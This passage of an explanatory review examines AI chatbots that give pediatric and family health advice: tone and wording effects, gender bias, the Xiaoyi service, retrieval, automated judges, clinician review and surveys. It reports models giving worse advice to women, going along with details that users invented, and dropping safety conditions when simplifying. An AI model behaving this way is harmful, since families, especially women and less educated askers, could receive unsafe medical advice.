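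Many families never receive a professional translation. Martos and colleagues note that these translations commonly take several days, and Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language. According to *Understanding language barriers within patient portals*, Spanish-speaking caregivers already paste medical text into translation software or ask their children to translate it. American rules require a qualified person to review machine translations of important medical text, but they don't stop a parent from using machine translation at home.

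### Spelling, tone and plain wording

Parents who write in the same language may still get different advice if one types carelessly or sounds frightened. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested this with questions from 61 invented cancer patients and 147 posts from a Reddit health forum. They changed one feature of each message, such as its tone or spacing, but not the clinical facts. Four models answered each version three times, and a small LLM recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home.

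The table gives results in percentage points above the noise floor. The last column covers cases where the model newly advised home care and clinicians' answers showed this was wrong.

| Change to the message | Home-care advice changed | Newly advised home care | Wrongly advised home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
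| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Typing errors changed the advice but did not clearly push it toward staying at home. Dramatic language had the largest effect and did push the advice toward staying at home, the more dangerous direction. This is worrying because frightened people often write dramatically.

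The models gave worse answers for women than for men. When messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients. Across most of the changes, they were also more likely to wrongly tell women that they didn't need to see a clinician. Even with every mention of gender removed, similar gaps appeared between patients whom a model guessed to be female and those it guessed to be male.

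Gourabathina and colleagues tested models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. They also used an LLM to rewrite the messages for tone and gender, and it may have altered more than they intended. They caution that their results show that models are fragile in general, and that a particular change to a message will not reliably push advice in one direction. The study did not look separately at parents' messages about children, so applying its results to those messages is an extrapolation.

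Newer models show a milder version of the problem. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 60 low-risk health questions, six of them pediatric, to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote each question both in precise medical terms and in the less technical, less organized wording of someone who knows little about medicine. All five models gave less informative answers to the second version, by an average of 0.12 points on a five-point scale. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, so the loss was in completeness and practical next steps.

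This effect is small, and the choice of model mattered much more than the wording: the weakest model, Llama 3.3, scored 0.6 to 0.8 points worse than the other four. The judge used the same checklist for both versions, though someone who asks in plain words may not want an explanation of how bone cells absorb calcium. Leaving out what to do next is a more serious omission. An informal tone alone made almost no difference to how informative the answers were. Chinese questions got slightly fuller answers than English ones.

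### Who appears to be asking

Models also adjust their answers to the asker's apparent role. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 19 mental health cases as a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one and a patient asking for themselves. Most of the cases involved long-term conditions such as bipolar disorder. They collected 35,055 answers from 41 models.

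The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to caregivers and patients and 66% of answers to clinicians, which is a sensible difference. But the treatments they mentioned also differed. When asked what they would recommend, the models mentioned lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder, in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. When the question was about medication, the shares were 91%, 83% and 79%. A patient who doesn't already know that a drug treatment exists is therefore much less likely to hear about it.

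The wording of the questions, rather than the asker's role, may have caused the difference. The clinician's version named the diagnosis and used the clipped style of a medical chart, while the patient's version was casual and misspelled. A caregiver who wrote "my daughter has binge-eating disorder" might get an answer closer to the clinician's. The audit also had no answer key, so it can't show which answers were better. There may be good reason to discuss therapy with a patient before raising a prescription drug.

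Telling the model that the user is a child helps. In the tests by Arif and colleagues, an instruction that the user was aged 7 to 11 raised the average score by 1.67 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.89 for hints in the child's wording. Part of the gain was inevitable, because the scoring rewarded language suited to a child, and a model can't provide that without some indication of who is asking. However, the LLM judge flagged factual inaccuracies in 7.6% of answers to questions with hints, compared with 3.4% of answers to questions without them. One possible reason is that the models oversimplified their explanations.

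### Reading level and lost conditions

The American Medical Association and the National Institutes of Health recommend writing patient materials at a sixth-grade level, which an average American child of 11 or 12 can read. Researchers usually estimate the level with a formula. A common one is the Flesch-Kincaid grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Pu and colleagues tested five assistants on parents' questions about anesthesia, and all five gave answers above the target sixth-grade reading level. Clinicians often exceed it too. The four emergency instructions that physicians wrote for Wu, Mackey and colleagues ranged from sixth to ninth grade. *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education* found that Chinese answers about pectus excavatum, a sunken breastbone, came close to the target. Answers from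 the least readable of five models had a median reading level of grade 7, although the Chinese scale may not match the American one.

A hospital could ask the model to simplify its answers, but the reading-level formula measures only the length of words and sentences.

| Version | Text | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Administer ibuprofen up to three times daily as needed for discomfort, provided that she is drinking adequately and is not vomiting. | 14.5 |
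| Simplified, condition lost | Give ibuprofen up to three times a day if she is in pain. | 4.0 |
| Simplified, condition kept | Give ibuprofen up to three times a day if she is in pain. Do not give it if she is throwing up or not drinking enough. | 4.0 |

The second version is easy to read and contains no false statement, but it leaves out the condition that protects the girl's kidneys, which ibuprofen can damage when a child is dehydrated. The third version keeps the condition and has the same reading grade level, so an evaluator who checked only reading level would rate the two equally.

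## Correcting errors in the system and catching the rest by review

A hospital can reduce harm from wrong answers by changing the system to give fewer of them, and by having someone check each answer before anyone acts on it. Xiaoyi, the Chinese advice service for caregivers, is a well-documented case of the first approach. Nobody checks its answers before a family reads them, so a child's safety depends on the system's accuracy and on whether the caregiver notices errors.

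### How a question passes through Xiaoyi

Children's Hospital of Chongqing Medical University and the company Zuoyi Tech launched Xiaoyi in April 2025 as a free service inside WeChat, China's most widely used social app. Caregivers register the child's sex and date of birth, then type, speak or upload a picture.

Suppose a father asks how much ibuprofen to give his feverish five-month-old. If he speaks, software turns his words into text. If he sends a photo of a rash or a lab report, a separate model only describes what is visible, and the main model, Qwen3-32B, does the medical reasoning. Qwen3-32B receives his question along with the baby's sex, date of birth and earlier consultations on the service.

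The model then identifies what information it still needs, calls a tool, and reads the result, repeating these steps until it has enough to answer. It can search clinical guidelines, the hospital's own treatment protocols and a collection of common questions. It can also calculate measures such as body mass index, plot growth on a standard chart, check which infections are spreading locally, or pass a complex case to a larger model. Finally, fixed rules check the drafted answer. In this example, a rule could block the ibuprofen because the baby is under six months old.

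Registration covers age but not weight, so even with a calculator, a dose based on weight depends on what the caregiver types.

### Results before and after the changes

Between April 7 and December 31, 2025, caregivers of 8,266 children started 16,074 conversations, 43.8% of them outside clinic hours. Wei and colleagues had a panel of 40 pediatricians rate 1,000 randomly selected conversations from the first three months. The team then rewrote the prompts, expanded the document collections, added the growth chart and introduced validation rules. The panel later rated another 1,000 conversations from August to December.

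| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations rated clinically appropriate | 61.4% | 87.4% |
| Conversations that fully resolved the caregiver's question | 65.2% | 74.3% |
| Conversations rated moderately inappropriate | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| Conversations rated severely inappropriate | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Answers with any fault | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| Answers with an unsuitable recommendation | 6.7% | 3.0% |
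| Answers that failed to ask for critical history | 2.7% | 0.4% |

Usefulness improved much less than appropriateness. After the changes, about a quarter of conversations still didn't fully resolve the caregiver's question.

The pediatricians no longer found the clearest medication errors, such as recommending chlorpheniramine, a sedating allergy drug, for an 18-month-old, or ibuprofen for a baby under six months. A fixed rule can catch both because it needs only the drug's name and the child's age. The remaining errors are harder to catch with rules. Xiaoyi still suggested feeding volumes or food textures that didn't suit an infant's age, and asked questions that required a one-year-old to report stomach pain. It also sometimes missed a caregiver's corrections to earlier information.

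Medication errors may have become rare without disappearing. Only about one conversation in ten was mainly about medication, or roughly 105 in a sample of 1,000. Finding no medication errors in that many conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. Xiaoyi averages 60 conversations a day, so if 0.9% are severely inappropriate, that is about one every two days.

### How much of the improvement is real

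Only one pediatrician rated each conversation, so Wei and colleagues couldn't measure how often two raters would agree. The raters also knew whether a conversation came from before or after the changes, and the changes were based on their own criticisms. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of ways to detect and reduce hallucinations, reports only moderate agreement among experts about the type and risk of a hallucination. A different panel might therefore have given quite different figures.

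Some of the improvement may matter little outside Chongqing. The panel faulted Xiaoyi for advising families to see a pediatrician without naming a subspecialty. That is reasonable in a large hospital with 31 pediatric subspecialties, but in many countries a general pediatrician is the right first contact.

The two samples also came from different seasons, and the average conversation shortened from 4.1 exchanges to 3.4. The company kept refining the platform throughout, so the effect of the pediatricians' advice can't be fully separated from other changes.

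Still, chance alone would rarely reduce the number of severely inappropriate conversations from 28 to 9, and every category of fault became less common. The answers probably improved, though by an uncertain amount. The study did not follow what families did next or how the children fared, so whether the children benefited is unknown.

### Looking up the facts

Retrieval means looking up passages in chosen documents and giving them to the model so it can base its answer on them. It helps most with facts that rarely appeared in the training text, such as the dose of an uncommon drug, and with guidelines newer than the model.

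A model can still misstate a passage it has been given. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) covers questions about European heart guidelines. Experts confirmed 59 entries as hallucinations. Of these, 42% gave a wrong numeric threshold, another 24% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, and only 10% invented an attribution. A reader has little reason to doubt a slightly wrong number when a real guideline is cited next to it.

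The search can also miss the passage that matters. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026), an opinion article, argues that this is the more dangerous failure for assistants that read long patient records. A clinician can check a statement against its cited source, but no citation points to a note the search never found. In Walter's case, an assistant that missed the nurse's note about the phone call could correctly cite the January note and still tell him to take spironolactone. The article acknowledges that nobody seems to have measured the effect of such misses on a large scale.

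### Accuracy and safety under different conditions

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (May 2026), Wind, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether retrieval makes answers safer as well as more accurate. They gave 34 models 200 text-only multiple-choice questions about radiology under six conditions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement. The last column counts risky wrong answers that a model gave consistently when asked the same question repeatedly.

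| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Consistent risky errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A clinician's passage supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same passage plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
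| As much retrieved text as the model could hold | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The clinicians knew the right answer when they wrote their passages, but a search engine has to find documents without it. The 94.1% is therefore an upper limit on what better documents could achieve, and real retrieval scored far below it.

The two kinds of search gave the clearest example of accuracy improving while safety worsened. The multi-step search raised accuracy by about two points, so a hospital that compared only accuracy would have chosen it, but consistent risky errors returned to the level the models had reached with no search.

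The separation is smaller than the paper's title suggests. High-risk errors made up 40% to 47% of all wrong answers in every condition, so they mostly fell as accuracy rose. The difference between the two searches in consistent risky errors also amounts to fewer than five of the 200 questions. Every model received the same search results, so a few bad passages could have misled many models at once.

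Two popular safeguards also did little. Asking a model the same question many times and taking its most common answer changed the average results by less than one percentage point. Majority votes among three models did no better than the best of the three alone, and on about 6% of questions all three chose the same wrong option. A hospital also could not filter out dangerous answers by how consistently a model gave them. In tests without any documents, the consistency score averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors.

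### Rules, further training and prompts

A fixed rule gives the same result every time, and a pharmacist can read it, test it and update it the day a drug warning changes. But it catches only the problems someone thought of in advance, and only if it receives the right facts. A rule against ibuprofen in young babies can't help if a mother asks about her baby while logged in under her older son's profile.

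Fine-tuning can address problems that nobody has written a rule for. Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, had a small model write eight answers to each question. A separate program scored the answers using a large database of drugs, diseases and normal physiological ranges, and training then made the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

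Physicians who didn't know which method had produced each answer found physiologically impossible statements in 5.1% of the new model's answers, compared with 14.1% for a version trained on people's preferences. The rate was about 9.8% for a version with a rule checker that could send an answer back for rewriting up to three times. The rule checker therefore reduced these errors, but less than the new model's training did.

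Experts invented all of these cases to provoke such errors. The paper's headline safety score of 90.8% is also weaker evidence than the physicians' ratings, because it comes from the same scoring program that guided the training. That program counted declining to answer as a failure, although "ask your doctor today" is the safest reply for some patients.

Further training can't make up for a weak or outdated model. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) tested ten open medical models released between 2022 and 2024. The models had an average factual score of 0.46 out of 1, compared with 0.92 for custom medical chatbots in OpenAI's store. Further training can also leave some bias in place, as it did in the pediatric triage audit.

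Cautionary prompts are the easiest correction, and one sharply reduced GPT-5's acceptance of invented details. Such a prompt helps when the model knows enough to object but would otherwise go along with the user. It can't supply a missing dose, and the model may not follow it, so a rule is better wherever possible.

### Automated checks

A second model can check answers or notes before a person sees them. In the cardiology study, an automated checker raised 606 flags, of which 284 were true hallucinations and 235 were the checker's mistakes. The rest came mostly from differences between sources or guideline versions. Recurring flags were more reliable. Of the entries flagged in all four arms of the experiment, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one.

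Automated checkers are much worse at finding missing facts than added or altered ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, started with notes they had checked against the transcript and corrected. They made a flawed copy of each note by deleting, adding or altering one fact, then tested whether an LLM judge scored the flawed copy below the original. Guessing would succeed half the time. Eight judge designs succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

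The judge probably misses omissions because they leave no text for it to examine. Rewording its instructions didn't solve this, but detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

Physicians and automated judges also flag different kinds of errors. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians reviewed 100 AI-drafted messages and flagged errors in 57, while two versions of an automated judge flagged 43 and 36. The physicians found more faults in clinical reasoning, and the judges found more in the wording. A clinic that relied on the judges would probably get clearer messages but miss some bad advice.

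### Clinicians who check drafts

Human review can work very well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition errors are often words that make no sense, which readers notice quickly. LLM errors usually read smoothly, so review may not work as well on them.

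Clinicians working unaided removed or rewrote only 47% of hallucinated sentences in medical summaries, according to *CARE* (2026). With automated flags, they fixed 56%. Only three clinicians took part, so the benefit of the flags is uncertain, but a large share of the hallucinated sentences remained either way.

*Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, from Mass General Brigham, describes an early study in which 7% of AI-drafted replies to patients were judged unsafe if left unedited. To bring that down to 1%, clinicians would have to catch six of every seven unsafe drafts. If they caught 47%, as in the summary test, 3.7% of replies would still be unsafe. The two tasks differ, so the 3.7% is only a rough estimate.

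In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another directly edited a GPT-4o draft, and a third told the model what to change. The doctors who edited directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%).

Some of the unchanged drafts contained advice the doctor wouldn't have given. One doctor tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair in the bath but didn't change a draft that said one week, because it was "not completely wrong". Other doctors caught real errors. One draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye, which is false, and another told them to fast for six hours when two is enough.

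Doctors took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 50 seconds to edit a draft that needed changes. The time savings came from the drafts they left unchanged, which must have taken about 21 seconds each, enough time to read a short paragraph but not to look anything up.

Even so, the results favored the drafts. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated as harmful 14 of the answers written from scratch, 7 of the edited drafts, and 5 of the drafts revised by instruction. Busy doctors write short answers, which can leave out warnings. The study had no planted errors, so it can't show what share of dangerous mistakes the doctors would have missed.

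In ordinary practice, many clinicians ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of them. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, which gave staff more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary detail can give physicians more to edit. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that the drafts did not consistently save time, although many clinicians felt they lightened the work.

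Reviewers also need to check whether a reply about a teenager discloses confidential information to a parent or other proxy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tse and colleagues of portal messages about patients aged 12 to 17. When a parent or other proxy had written the message, GPT-4 recognized this 76% of the time. It volunteered confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases. A pediatrician who checks only the medical facts could approve an accurate reply about contraception without noticing that it will go to the patient's mother.

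### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A draft reply at least starts with the patient's question, but when an assistant suggests a wrong diagnosis, it can change how the doctor sees the whole case.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that compared physicians who received some erroneous LLM advice with physicians who received error-free advice. All were trained in using AI and could choose whether to consult it. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists the model as ChatGPT-4o. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the control group scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and the group with some flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The gap was 18.3 points for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis.

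AI-Rx presents this as the effect of using AI, but both groups had AI advice. The trial therefore measured how much errors in the advice worsened doctors' performance, not whether doctors do better with an assistant than without one. The result is still discouraging, because training is the safeguard hospitals most often rely on.

The largest effect comes from a mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

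The suggestions were simulated ratings rather than text from an LLM, and their 30% error rate is higher than most hospitals would accept. But the experiment may understate the danger in one respect, because a doctor has far more reason to relax after an assistant has been right for months than after ten correct images.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were on their own. The same review reports that showing users the AI's reasons doesn't reliably protect them and can make them trust a wrong answer more.

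*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that the safety of pairing a doctor with a model depends on whether they fail on the same cases. Suppose each is wrong about 10% of patients. Both are wrong about only 1% if their errors are unrelated, but if they are wrong about the same patients, for instance because both overlook a rare childhood disease, a second opinion catches none of the errors. A doctor who reads the model's answer before making a diagnosis also starts to share its errors, so it may help to write down a diagnosis first, though this takes time.

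### What parents and patients notice

Families who use a chatbot at home have no one else to review its answers. In the best-known study of parents, done soon after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, researchers at the University of Kansas asked more than 100 parents to rate health texts written either by experts or by ChatGPT under an expert's supervision. According to Fox News, parents saw little difference between the two kinds of text in trustworthiness, expertise or accuracy, and when they did see a difference, they rated ChatGPT's text as more accurate and trustworthy.

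The news report's opening claim, that AI is gaining more of parents' trust than doctors are, is stronger than this result supports. The study suggests that parents can't tell a chatbot's text from an expert's by its style. It didn't test whether parents can spot errors, because an expert had supervised the ChatGPT text.

A medical chatbot's popularity is also a poor guide to its quality. In January 2026, Ogundoyin and colleagues collected details of 6,233 custom medical chatbots from OpenAI's store and tested 1,500 of them. Among the 1,000 most used, scores for accuracy and consistency had almost no correlation with the number of conversations or with positive and negative reviews (between −0.05 and 0.07). About 91% of all the chatbots had no ratings.

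Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that users rarely recognize clinical errors. They may be right, but their test is weak evidence. They appear to have asked each chatbot one exam-style question five times, which is a poor measure of how it answers other questions. A score that imprecise would barely correlate with user reviews even if users were good judges. The scoring could also be perverse, since five chatbots received a factual score of zero after declining to give medical advice.

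A simpler reason to distrust reviews is that most childhood fevers pass within days whatever a chatbot recommends. A parent who followed bad advice will often see the child recover and have no reason to complain.

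## How clinicians and families weigh the risks

Clinicians and families both worry that AI will get medical facts wrong, but many in both groups use it anyway. Fear of hallucination seems mainly to limit which tasks they give an assistant and to make them want a professional to check the result. The effect of demographic bias is harder to judge because surveys of families rarely cover it.

### What clinicians fear and what they use

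The best survey of pediatricians comes from a national career study run by the American Academy of Pediatrics. Gottschlich, Kist and colleagues (2026) report answers from 1,609 pediatricians, collected between April and July 2025 with a participation rate of 63%. Of these pediatricians, 78% were concerned about reliance on AI without human oversight, and 68% were concerned about AI's overall effect on children and adolescents. Only 6% were confident that developers give enough thought to children.

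Even so, 48% of the pediatricians surveyed had used AI at work in the previous year, and only 21% were more concerned than excited about using it more. Among the users, 39% had tried an ambient scribe, or about one in five of everyone surveyed. Most of those who had tried one said it saved time on documentation (77%) and let them focus more on patients (86%), but these benefits were self-reported rather than measured. All the participants finished residency between 2002 and 2018, so the survey also leaves out the youngest pediatricians.

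The American Medical Association's more recent *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 physicians across all specialties in January and February. It found that 72% had brought at least one AI tool into their work. Its headline figure of 81% includes physicians who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered.

| Use in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
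| Summarizing research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Summarizing patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Drafting replies to patients | 9% | 19% |
| Helping with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Physicians' use of AI grew least for diagnosis. They may be keeping AI away from tasks where an error would do the most harm, but they may also just want help with paperwork first.

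The survey with the most detailed questions about errors and bias has the weakest sample. For *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care*, Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues (2026) emailed 22,918 subscribers to the mailing list of an innovation center at Mass General Brigham. Only 335 (1.46%) completed the survey. Most of them worked in the northeastern United States, and just 13 were pediatricians. Subscribers to such a list probably like new technology more than their colleagues do. The survey ran in January and February 2025, well before the paper was published in September 2026.

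Among the respondents, 75.5% were concerned about errors in decision-making, 73.1% about algorithmic bias, 55.8% about data security and privacy, and 51.3% about overreliance. Only five people (1.5%) had no concerns. Respondents selected concerns from a list, so the percentages measure how many people recognized each problem but not how much it worried them.

Of the 335 respondents, 210 said they used LLMs or were considering it. Only five respondents had no concerns, so at least 205 of those 210 had some. Among all respondents, errors in decisions were the most common concern, but 57% named decision support as one of the most useful applications.

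Only 53 respondents (15.8%) had seen biased output themselves. This is weak evidence that bias is rare, because a clinician normally sees one answer about one patient and cannot know what the model would have advised for someone else with the same symptoms.

Physicians at Boston Children's Hospital were more evenly divided. Faria, Goturi and colleagues (2025), in *Triadic relations in healthcare*, received usable answers from 319 of 2,444 physicians (13%) between October 2024 and February 2025. About 31% were concerned about integrating generative AI into healthcare, 32% were not, and the rest were neutral. Nearly two-thirds had used generative AI, most often for letters and emails. Among the 110 physicians who explained their views, distrust of the technology or its data was the most common theme.

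### The conditions clinicians set

In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% of physicians said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and keep monitoring it, and 86% wanted their own practice and record-system vendor to assure data privacy. Recommendations from colleagues mattered much less.

Privacy was the only one of ten areas in which more physicians expected AI to do harm than good. Patient privacy concerned 71% of physicians when the tool came from outside their institution, but 42% when the institution provided it.

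Physicians also want to know who is responsible when an AI tool causes harm. Given seven possible regulatory actions, 31% ranked clear liability rules first, the largest share for any option. This concern is partly about hallucination, because a doctor who signs a note containing an invented finding may be held liable for the consequences. Surveys that list errors and liability separately may therefore understate how much errors matter to physicians.

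Rao and colleagues asked who should regulate LLMs. Professional associations had the most support (65.4%), followed by hospitals and other healthcare organizations (60%), government agencies (51.9%) and technology companies (29%). Professionals predictably preferred their own associations, and their answers don't show that such oversight would work better. Two-thirds of respondents had no confidence at all in existing oversight. Most respondents who worried about errors (77%) or bias (82%) favored regular audits.

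Clinicians also weigh the risks of AI against its potential to reduce their workload. In *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Training Needs for AI in Primary Care*, a survey of clinicians in the US Veterans Health Administration, 78% of 170 respondents chose less time on administrative tasks as one of their three main hopes for AI. Only 3.5% were mostly apprehensive.

Many clinicians want more training in AI, including 92% of the physicians in the American Medical Association's survey. In *Knowledge, attitudes and practices toward artificial intelligence among pediatricians in India*, only one of 116 pediatricians had received formal training. Training may be worthwhile, but in a trial of physicians who had received AI training, flawed AI advice still lowered diagnostic accuracy.

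### Clinicians' views of patients who use chatbots

Most of the Boston physicians (72%) thought generative AI should mainly aid physicians rather than deal directly with patients. But patients already use it directly, and in the American Medical Association's survey, 70% of physicians considered patients' use of general chatbots for health information positive or thought it made no difference.

Clinicians' comfort with patients using an LLM assistant depended on the question. About 68% were happy for patients to ask about medications and side effects, but nearly half would rarely or never want patients to use an assistant to interpret a pathology or radiology report. Being comfortable with medication questions makes sense when they concern a common side effect, but less so when the answer depends on the patient's other drugs and conditions.

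Patients often don't tell their doctors that they have consulted a chatbot, so the doctors can't correct any bad advice it gave. Although 30% of physicians believed that most of their patients used AI, 29% had never had a patient mention using it.

### Staff and caregivers in the same hospital

Separate surveys of clinicians and families are hard to compare because their questions differ. In *Self-reported understanding and attitudes of healthcare workers and caregivers toward artificial intelligence*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 102 staff and 159 caregivers at Fujian Children's Hospital in China the same questions between January and June 2026. The questions were mainly about general chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

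| Disadvantage selected | Staff | Caregivers |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy and possible misdiagnosis | 80.4% | 57.2% |
| Data privacy and security | 82.4% | 42.8% |
| Lack of human care | 75.5% | 35.2% |
| Unclear responsibility for a misdiagnosis | 66.7% | 59.7% |
| Decline in doctors' judgment | 58.8% | 46.5% |

The first three differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. Caregivers chose unclear responsibility slightly more often than misdiagnosis. They also trusted AI in medical decisions more than staff did, averaging 2.81 on a four-point scale compared with 2.49.

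Staff worried more than caregivers but were about as willing to use AI in future (2.86 for staff and 2.94 for caregivers), and they reported using it slightly more often. Nurses who worry more may still use chatbots less than other nurses, but group averages can't show this.

### What predicts willingness

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing Adoption of Large Language Models in Health Care*, looked for such differences between individuals. They surveyed 240 doctors and nurses and 480 adult patients and caregivers at five hospitals in four Chinese provinces between August 2024 and March 2025. About 48% of the professionals and 39% of the patients and caregivers said they were willing to adopt LLMs, but the study did not measure whether they later used them.

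Professionals who had already used an LLM had 5.6 times the odds of being willing to use one compared with those who had not, after adjustment for other factors. Trust (odds ratio 3.8) and clarity about legal responsibility (1.6) were also associated with greater willingness, while privacy concerns were associated with less (0.7). Among patients and caregivers, the odds ratios were 36 for trust and 2.0 for perceived usefulness. Yang and colleagues conclude that trust is the dominant factor in both groups.

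An odds ratio of 36 is so large that the two questions may have measured nearly the same thing, since someone who trusts a chatbot's medical answers will usually be willing to use it.

The labels for trust and usefulness were probably swapped in some of the paper's tables. Patients and caregivers first have an average score of 2.83 for trust and 2.61 for usefulness, but when the same people are split by willingness, the averages work out at 2.62 for trust and 2.83 for usefulness. The professionals' scores show the same reversal. The strongest predictor could therefore be usefulness rather than trust. This would change the meaning of the result, because low trust suggests a fear of errors, while low usefulness may only mean that people see no need for an assistant.

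Patients and caregivers with more education were also more willing. In the same tables, 42 of 73 people with a bachelor's degree were willing (58%), compared with 19 of 105 with primary schooling or less (18%). The exact figures are uncertain because the size of each education group differs between tables, but the gap is large. If it carries over into use, an assistant could mostly help families who already find medical information easier to understand.

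Interviews with 15 professionals and 15 patients or caregivers suggest that the two groups mean different things by trust. The professionals talked about misinformation, privacy and institutional accountability, and wanted training and tools that fit their work. Patients and caregivers cared more about plain explanations and reassurance. This is a safety risk because a wrong answer can also be plain and reassuring, and families have few other ways to judge it.

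### How families use chatbots

KFF (2026), an American health policy research organization, polled a nationally representative sample of 1,343 adults in February and March. Of these, 32% had used an AI chatbot in the previous year for information or advice about physical or mental health. A later KFF poll (2026), published in June, found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

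Speed was the most common motive in the first poll, with 65% of users calling it a major reason. But 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason (32% among those with household incomes below $40,000), and 18% had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. For these people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot's answer may be no professional advice.

Many users also act without a clinician's review. About 42% of those who asked about physical health and 58% of those who asked about mental health did not follow up with a doctor or other provider. Some of these questions presumably didn't need a visit.

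The gap between attitudes and behavior is clearest for privacy. Although 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, 41% of those who used the tools for health had uploaded such information, including test results or doctors' notes. Of those who had uploaded it, 65% were concerned about privacy.

Yam reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. In KFF's poll, 92% of those who asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but only 19% were very satisfied. User satisfaction is weak evidence that the answers are accurate.

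Lurie Children's Hospital in Chicago surveyed 1,004 American parents in April 2026 for *AI and Parenting* and found that 81% had used AI for some parenting task. Health or medical information was the most common use (53%), but it also ranked second among the kinds of advice parents were most hesitant to rely on, at 38%, behind discipline at 50%. The hospital does not explain how it recruited the parents, so the 81% may not represent all American parents.

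Of the parents surveyed, 31% had followed AI advice over their own instincts. Only 30% of that group, or about 9% of all the parents, had done so on a health matter. We don't know whether the advice was wrong. The 9% could include a mother who wanted to wait until morning but took her baby to the hospital because a chatbot advised it.

Half of the parents said they always double-check AI advice before following it, and 9% said they never do, though people tend to overstate careful habits in surveys. Parents can be much warier of particular uses, such as mental health chatbots for children. Powell (2026), in *Mental health chatbots for kids?*, reports a survey in which 76% of parents were less than comfortable with these chatbots, despite a shortage of therapists.

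### Families living with a child's long-term illness

General polls provide little information about families who manage an illness for years. In *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot*, Lau, Kupiec and Livermore (2025) studied British families of children with rheumatic diseases, such as juvenile arthritis. They held a workshop with 13 parents and nine young people in May 2024, then collected questionnaires from 36 parents and 11 young people.

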